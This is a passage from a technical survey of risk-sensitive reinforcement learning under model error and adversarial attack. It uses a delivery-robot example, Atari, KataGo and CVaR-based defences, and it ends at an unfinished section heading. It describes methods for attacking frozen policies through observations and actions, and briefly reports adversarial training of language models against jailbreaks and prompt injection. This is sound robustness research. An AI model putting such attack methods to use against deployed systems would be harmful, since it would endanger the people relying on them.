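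This is a large gain for a small sacrifice, but their theorem doesn't explain it. Moving an obstacle makes a collision possible on a square where the training model gave it a probability of zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. The policy did well because random moves in training had led it to keep its distance from obstacles, and that distance also helped when the obstacles moved by one square. It wouldn't have helped against an obstacle in the middle of the policy's usual path. The policy also came from the value iteration method that Hau and colleagues later showed to be unreliable, so it may not have been the best policy for that risk level.

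*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* reports a cart-pole test in which agents trained with a pole length of 0.5 had to balance poles between 0.2 and 0.8 long. Each algorithm had ten training runs with different random seeds. At the original length, the average scores hardly differed. As the length moved away from 0.5, scores in the worst tenth of the risk-neutral policy-gradient agent's runs fell quickly, while the risk-averse agent (β = −0.1) held up over the widest range of lengths.

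Here too, something other than the duality formula seems to explain the robustness. The usual cart-pole simulator is deterministic, so a pole of a different length produces movements that were impossible under the training model, which makes the relative entropy infinite. The risk-seeking agent (β = 0.1) also coped with a wider range of pole lengths than the risk-neutral one, although in theory it should have prepared for more favourable conditions than those it trained in. Both risk-sensitive agents learned faster, so part of their robustness may come from better training.

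A second algorithm, an actor-critic, gave results closer to the theory. Risk aversion clearly helped with changes in pole length, while seeking risk helped only slightly. Both gains were over a risk-neutral agent that had trained longer to reach a similar standard, for 5,000 episodes rather than 2,000. Small negative values of β all worked about equally well. On a harder task with a double pendulum, the risk-averse actor-critic was more robust only to small changes in length.

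A calculated budget covers every model error within its limit, including errors nobody has tried. Testing the policy in altered environments can cover errors outside that limit, but only those that someone thought to include.

### Applying the measure across plausible models

Setting α from the edge of a confidence interval gives an extreme crash rate as much weight as a likely one. Bayesian methods instead weight plausible models by how likely the designer believes each one is, and apply the risk measure to the differences between them.

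For a single delivery, a risk measure applied only to chance gives the same value to the earlier even bet between crash rates of 0 and 10 per cent and to a known rate of 5 per cent. But at α = 0.5, the CVaR taken across the models' average returns is 7 for the bet and 8.5 for the known rate, so the robot takes the safe route only when it faces the bet.

With real data, the designer can compute the beliefs using Bayes' rule. Suppose all crash rates seem equally likely at first, and the designer then sees five crashes in 100 runs. The expected crash rate is then 5.9 per cent, at which the fast route is worth 8.2, so a designer who averages over the models still chooses it. The worst tenth of the beliefs has an average crash rate of about 10.5 per cent, so the fast route's CVaR across models at α = 0.1 is about 6.8, and the robot takes the safe route. After 500 crashes in 10,000 runs, the same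 calculation gives about 8.4, and the robot takes the fast route. Its choice changes without any change to α because the extra data narrows the beliefs.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis gave two algorithms for this kind of objective, using exponential utility in place of CVaR. The first keeps a separate table of Q-values for each candidate model. In each state it converts every model's Q-value into a utility, takes their average weighted by the beliefs, and picks the best action. It then updates all the tables assuming the agent takes that action, since the agent must act without knowing which model is true. The second, a policy-gradient method for larger problems, weights each model's gradient by the exponential of β times the policy's average return under that model, so the models in which the policy does badly have the most influence.

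The first algorithm was tested on a task in which the agent moves along a chain towards a large reward and may fall back to the start. When the environment stayed the same, the agents could learn it, and all the methods found the same behaviour. When each episode used a newly drawn environment, the agents always remained partly uncertain about it, and only the first algorithm found a good risk-averse policy. A version that was averse only to chance, and not to this uncertainty, failed to find one.

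*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) extends the approach to any coherent risk measure that meets some technical conditions. The dual formula now applies to the posterior over models, so with CVaR the opponent may multiply any model's posterior probability by up to 1/α. The algorithm samples models from the posterior, finds those under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy on them. The loss within each model can itself be risk-sensitive, so a designer can handle randomness within a model and uncertainty about the model separately, instead of using one α for both.

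The paper tests the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid game with slippery ice, using 50 independent datasets. The table shows the average loss (lower is better). The paper's risk scale is the reverse of the one used here, so its 0.9 appears as α = 0.1.

| Method | Loss with 5 data points | Loss with 50 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate of the model | 37.06 | 33.34 |
| Worst case near that estimate, best of three settings | 35.22 | 32.86 |
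| Plain average over beliefs | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| CVaR over beliefs at α = 0.1 | 32.85 | 32.74 |
| Best policy for the true model | 32.50 | 32.50 |

With five data points, the policy based on a single estimate loses 4.6 more than the best possible policy. Averaging over beliefs reduces that gap by 3.2, and risk aversion reduces it by another 1.0. Most of the benefit comes from accounting for model uncertainty, and a smaller part from being pessimistic about it. With 50 data points, risk aversion improves the result by only 0.04.

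Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy under their objective approaches the best policy for the true model as data accumulate, provided the true model is among the candidates. If crashes in different parts of the yard are independent in every candidate model, more data will make the designer more confident about the crash rate in each part, but no reweighting of these beliefs will account for a power cut that stops every robot at once.

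## Why adversarial perturbations can escape a risk measure

An attacker, unlike an accident such as a power cut, can search for whatever the training model left out. Risk aversion still protects against some attackers. How much it helps depends on what they can change, how often they can change it, and how the robot's policy responds.

### What an attacker can change

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, define an attack for each point at which an agent and its environment exchange information. A state attack changes the environment's state, an observation attack changes what the agent sees, an action attack changes what it does, and a reward attack changes the reward it receives. The attacker can choose only feasible manipulations, such as those that are physically possible and would not arouse suspicion.

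Reward attacks matter mostly during training, because a trained policy usually does not use rewards to choose actions. A static CVaR policy that tracks its remaining target is an exception. In the earlier example with two deliveries, an attacker who faked the record of a crash would send the robot through the yard on its second trip.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP, the standard model of observation attacks. It extends an ordinary MDP with a set B(s) for every state s, containing the states that the attacker can make s look like. These are usually states close to s, such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error. When the true state is s, the attacker picks some ŝ from B(s) and the agent draws its action from π(a | ŝ). The environment then transitions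 from the true state, with probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model for action attacks. The agent chooses a, the attacker adds δ, and the environment receives a + δ, where each component of δ is at most ε in absolute value. The same model can describe unintended control errors.

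An opponent acting in the same world can't tamper with the agent's sensors or motors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, model this case as a two-player game in which the next state depends on both players' actions:

P(s′ | s, a, o),

where o is the opponent's action. The opponent influences what the agent sees only by moving. Another driver can appear in a car's camera image, for example, but can't alter chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neutral agents in settings with several parties, including simulated driving.

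### Events that never happened in training

Suppose the delivery robot's safe route returned 8 on every training run. An attacker now barricades it, trapping the robot and giving a return of −50. None of the measures can give weight to an event that never happens in training, so the safe route's value is still 8 at every risk level. Even at their most cautious settings, CVaR (α near 0) and Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule (κ near 1) reflect only the worst of the outcomes that can occur in training, as Godbout and Durand note for CVaR.

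Risk aversion even makes this attack easier. A robot trained with CVaR at α = 0.1 takes the safe route every time, so the attacker knows where to put the barricade.

A very rare event is in practice no different from an impossible one. If barricades occur once in a million runs and the agent trains on 100,000 runs, it has a 90 per cent chance of never encountering one.

One remedy is to widen the training distribution by adding barricades to the simulator. If they appear on one delivery in a thousand, the safe route's CVaR at α = 0.1 falls to 7.42. This value accounts for real barricades on up to 1 per cent of deliveries, but an attacker who blocks every delivery exceeds that rate a hundredfold.

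A smaller α would cover this attacker too, but the choice of route would then depend on a barricade rate the designer made up. The robot switches to the fast route when α is below about 0.002 if that rate is one in a thousand, and below about 0.02 if it is one in a hundred.

Widening the distribution also works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and random variation is a poor way to find the rest. Gleave and colleagues tested simulated robots against opponents that moved at random or not at all. In two kinds of game, these opponents won less than 1 per cent of the time, although the robots had never trained against anything like them. In a penalty shootout, they won 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Adding random opponents to the first two games would therefore have revealed almost no problems, but in one of those games an opponent trained to exploit the robot won 86 per cent of the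 time.

### Attacks that exceed the cap

Even when the accident occurred in training, an attacker can increase its probability by more than the factor of 1/α that CVaR covers. With α = 0.1, CVaR covers a tenfold increase, but an attacker who causes a crash on every fast run makes crashes 20 times as likely. The route's CVaR is −5, but the robot earns −20.

This error can change the robot's decision. Suppose the safe route is closed and the robot can either cross the yard or abandon the delivery for a return of −10. At α = 0.1 it crosses, because −5 is better than −10, but it would abandon the delivery if its calculation included the attacker.

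The other measures fail differently. An expectile with κ below 1 always gives a clean run some probability, so it never reaches −20. For an attacker who always succeeds, the entropic floor at β = −0.1 is −26.7, which is correct but lower than the worst return the robot can get.

A designer can lower α to 0.05, which allows the full factor of 20 and gives the right value of −20. In general, α must be no larger than the accident's rate in training, so when accidents are rare, the tail again contains too few runs to learn from. If the attacker strikes on every delivery of a long run, the designer needs nested CVaR, as for any error that recurs at each step.

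Setting a low α also means treating every rare misfortune as nearly certain, including those that no attacker could cause, such as a lightning strike. A designer who knows what an attacker can do will lose less performance by modelling those capabilities directly.

### Attacks that work through the policy

Suppose the robot gets a camera that shows whether the lane through the yard is blocked, which happens on 5 per cent of runs. The fast route returns 10 if the lane is clear and −20 if it is blocked, because the robot crashes. The obvious policy is to take the fast route when the lane looks clear and the safe route otherwise. An attacker who controls the picture can make a blocked lane look clear and vice versa.

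| Policy | Average, no attack | CVaR at 0.1, no attack | Average under attack | CVaR at 0.1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the camera | 9.9 | 9 | 6.6 | −6 |
| Always take the fast route | 8.5 | −5 | 8.5 | −5 |
| Always take the safe route | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Without an attack, following the camera never returns less than 8. Every measure that satisfies the monotonicity axiom, however risk-averse, must therefore rate it at least as highly as always taking the safe route. Under attack, following the camera is the worst of the three policies in both columns. The measure is calculated only from the returns a policy produces in training, and these don't show how much the policy relies on its camera.

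The optimality equation shows why reweighting can't represent this attack. With nested risk, each state has its own equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over q of Σ q(s′) V(s′) },

where q runs over the altered transition probabilities that the budget allows. The agent knows the true state and can choose the best action for it. Under an observation attack, the value of a policy π is

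V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over actions. The transition probabilities P stay as they were, and the attacker instead chooses which entry of the policy the agent uses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns readers not to confuse the two problems, because papers call both of them robust reinforcement learning.

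For a fixed policy, the second equation is easy to solve because repeated updates converge as they do in an ordinary MDP. But a designer can't find the best policy by improving one state at a time. The policy's entry for ŝ applies in every state that the attacker can disguise as ŝ, so an action that is better in one of those states may be worse in another.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example that has three states and two actions. One action earns a point in the first state, and the other earns a point in the remaining two. The attacker can make any state look like any other, and γ is 0.99. The best ordinary policy is worth 100 without an attack and 0 with one, because the attacker can make it pick the wrong action every time. A policy that picks actions at random is worth 50 in both cases, since its choice doesn't depend on the observed state.

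Always taking the second action is worth 0 from the first state and 100 from the other two. Choosing at random is therefore better from the first state and worse from the others. No memoryless policy is best from every state, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is.

Memory can help an agent spot false observations. If the robot saw a heavy pallet in the lane a second ago, a picture of an empty lane is suspicious. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) notes that an agent facing an attacker with a fixed strategy has an ordinary problem of partial information, where the best action can depend on the agent's beliefs about the true state.

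Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, computed the effect of memory in a short stretch of the Atari game Freeway, with two starting positions that the attacker could make look alike. The agent's value was 0.857 without an attacker. With an attacker, it was 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so giving both sides memory recovered more than half of the loss.

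The attacker can use memory too. In a small game that Kaplowitz and colleagues designed, the agent's value fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gained memory, because the attacker could then choose its perturbation according to the agent's first action. They also proved that even with memory, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state. A best policy exists for a known starting distribution, but in their tests computing it took 20 to 30 times as long with every two extra steps.

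Action attacks are easier to defend against than observation attacks. McMahan and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately optimal defence against observation attacks is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. If the attacker can't alter observations and the agent sees the full state, an optimal defence against a purely hostile attacker can be computed in polynomial time. The designer can find it by treating the attacker as a second player who moves after the agent, and working backwards. Randomising doesn't help here, because McMahan and colleagues' attacker sees the chosen action before changing it.

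The damage from an attack depends on the policy, even when the attacker's powers stay the same. McMahan and colleagues let an attacker interfere in two unguarded corners of a grid with patches of lava. The best ordinary route passed through one of these corners, and its return fell from 3 to −100 under an observation attack and to −160 under an action attack. A route between the corners also returned 3 and lost nothing. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot navigation example in which sensor errors spread evenly in all directions barely disturbed the robot, but errors of the same total size concentrated in front of it kept it from reaching its goal.

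The reply is to put the attacker into the objective and look for the policy with the best return under the worst permitted attack. Nie and colleagues do this for actions with a second critic, which learns

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over δ of Q(s′, a′ + δ) ],

where a′ is the policy's next action. A designer can also combine both ideas and apply the risk measure to the return under attack. In the camera example, this selects the safe route at α = 0.1, while the plain average under attack selects the fast one.

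An option that needs less computation is to penalise a policy for changing its actions when its observations change slightly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that an attack lowers the value by at most a constant times the largest such change, measured as the total variation distance between the action probabilities (half the sum of their absolute differences). With γ = 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if this distance is below about 0.01.

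All these defences hold only for the attacks that the designer included. A policy that withstands every perturbed observation in B(s) may fail against one just outside it.

### An attacker who studies the finished policy

A risk measure describes one fixed distribution of returns, whereas an attacker can wait until training is over and design the disturbance around the policy. CVaR's guarantee still covers any attacker who stays within the budget, because its imaginary opponent also moves after the agent has committed to a policy. Studying the policy does, however, help an attacker find cases that the budget doesn't cover.

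Adversarial perturbations can be easy to find. Once the policy is fixed, it is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can search for them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed policy realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

In 2019, researchers demonstrated an adversarial attack on simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86 per cent after less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner had received. The adversary never stood up, and lay on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner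 won 99 per cent of games, so the harm came from what the runner saw. However, a runner that couldn't see its opponent's position did worse against normal blockers, which won 78 per cent of games.

Greater skill did not remove the problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to outplay any human. The adversaries, which lost to amateurs, won by luring KataGo into leaving a large ring of stones open to capture.

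None of these systems had a risk-averse objective, but one probably would not have helped. If a game can only be won or lost, the probability of winning determines the whole distribution of results. Every monotone risk measure that depends only on this distribution therefore ranks policies by their probability of winning, apart from ties, so a risk-averse player would have the same aim as a risk-neutral one.

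The usual defence is to retrain the policy against each successful attack. In theory, this could end in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Gleave (2020) notes in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that no adversary could exploit a policy that played such an equilibrium.

Early attempts stopped well short of this. Retraining cut the success rate of the original blocking adversary from 87 to about 10 per cent, but a newly trained adversary won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner instead. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The final version beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program, then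 beat it in 81 per cent of games with another version of the ring attack.

More recent results with language models are better. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training a model alongside an attacker reduced the success rates of four adaptive attack methods from 45–62 per cent to 7–25 per cent. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that robustness to prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into a model's input, rose almost steadily as attacker and defender trained together, including on tests not used in training. Attackers trained against a frozen defender learned tricks that worked mainly on that defender. This suggests that it is better to train both sides together, although a 7 per cent success rate is still high if the attacker can keep trying.

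### Attacks that stay inside the budget

CVaR's floor holds under an attack on a fixed policy if the attack makes no return more than 1/α times as likely as before, whether it comes through the camera, the motors or another driver. The cause doesn't need to have occurred in training, as long as the resulting return did. For example, suppose an attacker pushes pallets into the robot's path, though no pallet ever moved in training. If these crashes return −20 like any other, the floor of −5 holds up to a crash rate of 50 per cent.

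The condition is easiest to check when something outside the policy limits the attacker's access. Suppose accidents happen at a rate p in training, and an attacker can turn a fraction f of the otherwise clean runs into the same accident. The attack stays inside the budget if

f ≤ p(1 − α) / (α(1 − p)).

| Accident rate in training | Largest share of clean runs the attacker may ruin at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
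| 5% | 47% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0 |

So a guard who stops most intruders could make the robot's guarantee hold on the fast route. The attack described earlier, which blocked one fast run in fifty, is well within the limit, and α = 0.72 would be enough to cover it. The protection is weakest against the accidents that were rarest in training.

A valid guarantee can still be of little use. In Gleave and colleagues' game, the runner lost 47 per cent of its games to a normal blocker. CVaR at α = 0.5 therefore guarantees that the runner wins at least 6 per cent against any opponent that no more than doubles that loss rate. The adversary stayed within this limit, and the runner won about 14 per cent of its games against it.

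For observation attacks, a designer can sometimes establish the guarantee from the policy alone. If the policy is random and no permitted perturbation of the observation can make any action more than c times as likely, then no run of T decisions can become more than cᵀ times as likely. Static CVaR therefore covers every such attack if cᵀ ≤ 1/α. A deterministic policy fails this test if a permitted perturbation changes its action.

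If the robot with the camera takes the fast route with probability 0.9 when the lane looks clear and 0.09 when it looks blocked, c is 10. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 6.74 without an attack, and its average under the worst attack is 6.91, which is still above that floor. Methods such as Luo and Delage's nested actor-critic lose this protection because they take a plain average over the agent's own random choices instead of counting them as risk.

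But on 0.45 per cent of all runs, the robot now drives into a lane it correctly sees is blocked, even when nobody is attacking it. Always taking the safe route guarantees 8 without any such crashes. Over ten decisions, c can be at most 1.26, which leaves the robot almost unable to respond to what it sees.

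## Testing and strengthening a risk-averse policy under attack

The delivery robot with a camera shows why a policy needs several kinds of test. The lane through the yard is normally blocked on 5 per cent of runs. The table gives each policy's CVaR at α = 0.1.

| Policy | No disturbance | Lane blocked on 8% of runs | 2% of pictures wrong at random | Attacker controls the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
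| Follow the camera | 9 | 8.4 | 8.3 | −6 |
| Always take the fast route | −5 | −14 | −5 | −5 |
| Always take the safe route | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Following the camera is the best policy in the first three tests but the worst in the last, so an evaluator who stopped after the noise test would recommend it.

### The tests and the number of runs

Testing should start with the tail of the returns when nobody interferes, because all later results need something to compare with. This takes more runs than people tend to expect, since 100 runs leave only five in the worst 5 per cent. The standard error of a CVaR estimate from N runs is roughly

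(standard deviation of the shortfall below the cut-off) / (α√N).

The shortfall on the fast route has a standard deviation of 6.5, so with 100 runs at α = 0.1, the estimate of −5 has a standard error of 6.5. Reducing the standard error to 1 takes about 4,300 runs. Failure rates are even harder to estimate when no failures occur in the test. After 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent.

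These numbers apply to each trained policy separately. Results vary between training seeds, so the evaluator should test several policies and report the worst result as well as the average.

The next two tests take little compute. In the first, the evaluator varies the dynamics, such as the robot's mass or the failure rate, over a range wider than the expected error. In the second, the evaluator adds random noise to observations and actions at several strengths.

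The evaluator freezes the policy and trains an attacker against it by reinforcement learning. The attacker's reward is usually the negative of the policy's. If the tail matters most, the reward can instead be the amount by which the policy's return falls below a cut-off, because the attack that most lowers the average may not be the one that most lowers the tail. The evaluator should train attackers from several starting points, vary how much they may change, and report the most damaging one. The adversaries that beat the simulated runner and the Go program needed less than 5 per cent of their victims' training, so an attacker given a smaller share than that is a weak test. Even a thorough search gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, since a better attacker may exist.

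Testing a risk-averse policy under attack needs two baselines. A risk-neutral policy with the same training budget shows whether risk aversion helped, and an adversarially trained policy shows whether adversarial training would have been a better use of the effort.

### How much a weak attack can miss

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, ran several of these tests on a CVaR method. Their theory concerns the value function range, which is the value of the best state minus the value of the worst. Let d be the largest total variation distance between the original and the disturbed transition probabilities. The average return then changes by at most

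γ/(1 − γ) · d · range.

(Their theorem prints twice this amount, but their proof gives the smaller one.) For an observation attack, d measures the change in the action probabilities instead, and the limit is

γ/(1 − γ) · d · range + 2/(1 − γ) · d · R_max,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. Intuitively, if all states are worth about the same, it matters little which one a disturbance leads to. With γ = 0.99 and a range of 20 times R_max, the second limit is 2,180 · d · R_max. The constant in the earlier bound by Zhang, Chen and colleagues was about 19,800.

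Ying and colleagues narrow the range by raising its lower end. They use the CVaR of the return as a substitute for the value of the worst state, because that value is hard to estimate and focusing on it makes policies too pessimistic. Their algorithm, CPPO, maximises the average return while keeping CVaR above a limit, which it adjusts based on the worst runs in the previous batch.

CVaR is only loosely connected to the bound, because it reflects the states that ordinary runs visit, and a disturbance can lead the agent to states it would never normally reach. CVaR training also does not reduce d for an observation attack. The robot that follows its camera has a range of only 2, but its d is 1 because a false picture always changes its action.

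A policy can also have a narrow range of returns because it does badly everywhere. This is why two of the comparison algorithms lost almost no return under disturbance. On the four-legged robot Ant, one of them averaged a return of 7, compared with 3,515 for CPPO. Evaluators should therefore compare policies' returns under attack, not the percentage they lose.

Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per algorithm on each of five simulated robots. Without disturbance, CPPO had a higher average return than PPO, its risk-neutral counterpart, on all five. The difference was more than two standard errors only on Swimmer (182.5 against 122.0), but there was no sign that the CVaR limit reduced average return. They then changed the robots' mass, added Gaussian noise to their observations, and tried a gradient attack, which shifts each sensor reading slightly in the direction estimated to be most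 harmful from a single calculation. CPPO did better than the other algorithms in all three tests, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. They reported average returns rather than the tails of the return distribution, and did not include an adversarially trained baseline.

The gradient attack uses the finished policy but considers only the current step, so it can greatly understate the damage an attacker could do. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested RADIAL-DQN, an agent trained to limit the effect of small changes to the image, on the Atari game RoadRunner. It scored 44,675 without an attack and 38,576, or 14 per cent less, under a gradient attack with ten steps of refinement. Under an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to do lasting damage, it scored 1,290, which puts the worst-case loss at 97 per cent or more. Ying and colleagues'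 results are therefore encouraging about noise and changes in mass, but they are little evidence of robustness to a determined attacker.

### Putting an adversary into training

In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) trained a risk-averse driver against a risk-seeking adversary in a racing simulator. The two took turns controlling the same car, the driver for ten actions and then the adversary for one. Good driving earned small rewards, and getting damaged or stuck carried a penalty of 2.5.

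Each player had a network with ten output heads, each trained on a different sample of the data, which gave ten estimates of an action's value. The driver subtracted a multiple of the variance between these estimates from an action's value, and the adversary added it. The comparison included six kinds of training. The scores are crash penalties per episode, so the best possible score is zero.

| Driver's training | No interference | Random actions | Learned adversary |
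|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten heads | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ten heads, random actions | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ten heads, random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ten heads, adversary, risk terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Against the learned adversary, the risk term made almost no difference for drivers trained with random actions, but adding risk terms reduced the penalty by a factor of ten for drivers trained with an adversary. This suggests that risk aversion helps only if an adversary exposes the driver to danger during training. However, the last row changes the adversary's objective as well as the driver's, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

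The variance here measures disagreement between estimates, which reflects lack of knowledge more than chance, so it isn't a risk measure of the return. The finished driver chose actions by the average of the ten heads, without using the variance, so the risk terms affected only which situations came up in training. Pan and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new adversary against each finished driver. If they reused the one from training, the best driver had already trained against it.

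Pan and colleagues introduced their adversary only after 550,000 steps, because a driver that faced it from the start never earned any reward. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) addresses the same problem by penalising the adversary for attacking when the agent is already in a high-risk state. The adversary then applies its strongest disturbances in safer states, where the agent can learn more from them, whereas Pan and colleagues' adversary seeks out risk.

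Training against an adversary can also optimise CVaR itself. *ACReL*, by Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), turns the imaginary opponent from the CVaR formula into a second learner, with Chow and colleagues' budget of 1/α for the whole run. After each step, the adversary divides its remaining budget by the factor it had applied to the probability of the state that the agent reached. For example, an adversary that has a budget of 25 and makes a slip five times as likely has 5 left after the slip. The budget grows if the agent reaches a state that the adversary had made less likely.

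Both players use ordinary reinforcement learning, one to maximise the average return and the other to minimise it. If neither can gain more than ε by changing its strategy, the agent's static CVaR is within ε of the best that a policy based on the current state can achieve. The agent doesn't see the adversary's budget, so it can't exploit that information in the way that made Chow and colleagues' 2015 update unreliable. The proof that training reaches such an equilibrium is weaker because it assumes a convexity condition that problems with neural networks generally don't meet.

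Godbout and colleagues tested the method in a grid where the agent started beside lava and moved at random 10 per cent of the time. At α = 0.01, one of ten training runs ended with the agent waiting by a wall until time ran out, compared with eight of ten for a distributional critic that applies CVaR at each decision. The count leaves out another failure they observed, in which the agent learned to walk straight into the lava. The return for doing so was −1.07, better than the −1.40 for waiting, so more risk aversion would not discourage it.

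This kind of adversary is useful for training but adds little as a test. The strongest version lowers the average return exactly to CVaR, so an evaluator could get the same value by running the policy without the adversary and averaging its worst returns.

Liang and colleagues' own method covers attacks that work through the policy. A second critic learns what each action is worth if the attacker interferes from the next step on:

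Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ],

where A(s′) contains every action that the attacker can make the policy take by altering its view of s′. Nie and colleagues' 2025 critic for action attacks has the same structure, but its minimum runs over changes to the motor commands.

To find A(s′), Liang and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the network's outputs for all permitted observations. The resulting set may include a few extra actions, which makes the estimate more pessimistic. The critic can learn from stored data, without a trained attacker. Training also penalises changes in action, as in the work of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, with the penalty weighted most heavily in states where a wrong action does more harm.

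Like a risk-averse agent, an agent trained this way avoids states where one wrong action would be disastrous. But its caution depends on what an attacker could make it do, not on how often accidents happen in training. The table shows scores on four Atari games. The attacker was trained by reinforcement learning and could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of its range.

| Game | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Worst-case-aware agent, no attack | Worst-case-aware agent, attacked |
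|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −19.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 4.7 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 102 | 1,220 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | 45,527 | 203 | 44,156 | 8,239 |

The protection is worthwhile because it lowers the score by at most 8 per cent when there is no attack. But it is far from complete, since the attacker still lowers the score in RoadRunner by 81 per cent.

### Calculating a floor for every attack

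A search for attacks can't prove that no worse attack exists. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) calculate a lower bound on the entropic value that holds for every observation attack up to a given size.

They start by smoothing the policy. The agent adds its own Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each observation before it acts. If an attacker then shifts an observation by a distance δ, the agent sees a draw from a bell curve that has moved by δ, and the old and new curves largely overlap. The total variation distance between them is

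2Φ(δ/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of a fifth of σ gives a distance of 0.08. CVaR's cap on likelihood ratios can't cover this attack, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves has no upper limit, but the distance between them is still small.

The attacker's possible effects on a whole run form a complicated set, so Li and colleagues replace it with a larger and simpler one. This contains every distribution of runs q whose divergence from the unattacked distribution p is at most ε′:

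D(q‖p) = E_p[φ(q/p)] ≤ ε′.

The function φ determines the type of divergence, and one choice of φ gives the total variation distance. The larger set includes everything the attacker can do, so its worst case is at least as bad as the real one, and a lower bound on performance over the larger set also holds against the real attacker.

They then use duality to turn the search over all these distributions into a search for two numbers, ξ and η:

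max over ξ > 0 and η of ξ · ( η − E_p[ φ*( η + ε′ + exp(βG)/ξ ) ] ),

where φ*(x) is the maximum of xy − φ(y) over y > 0. The expectation covers only unattacked runs, so a simulator is enough to estimate it. The result is a floor under −E[exp(βG)]. Reversing its sign, taking the logarithm and dividing by β converts it into a return.

With total variation, the attacker can move a share ε′ of the probability from the best runs to the worst. Suppose a smoothed policy has the same distribution of returns as the robot's fast route, and ε′ is 0.08. The attacker can then raise the crash probability from 5 to 13 per cent, which lowers the average return from 8.5 to 6.1 and the entropic value at β = −0.1 from 3.3 to about −2.5.

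The last step allows for sampling error. Li and colleagues choose ξ and η with a small batch of runs, evaluate the formula on a larger one, and subtract a margin so that the floor holds with 99 per cent confidence. With 10,000 runs, the margin lowers the floor in the example to about −3.3. The margin is large because it depends on the full range of exp(βG). Readers reproducing the method will find that the printed pseudocode applies the exponential after every reward, whereas the theory applies it once, to the total.

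Li and colleagues calculated these floors for Lunar Lander and the balancing task CartPole. Policies from risk-averse training generally had higher floors than risk-neutral ones, especially under large attacks. This was true even of floors on the plain average. In Lunar Lander, the floor on the average rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The advantage under large attacks may arise because the comparison there depends almost entirely on each policy's worst unattacked runs, which risk-averse training improves anyway. In Lunar Lander, σ was 0.05 and attack sizes went up to 1, or 20 times σ. At four times σ, the total variation distance is already 0.95, so the formula replaces nearly all runs with the worst one. Li and colleagues ran no attacker, so it is also unknown how far above these floors returns would stay under real attacks.

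### What if the attacker doesn't stop after the first observation?

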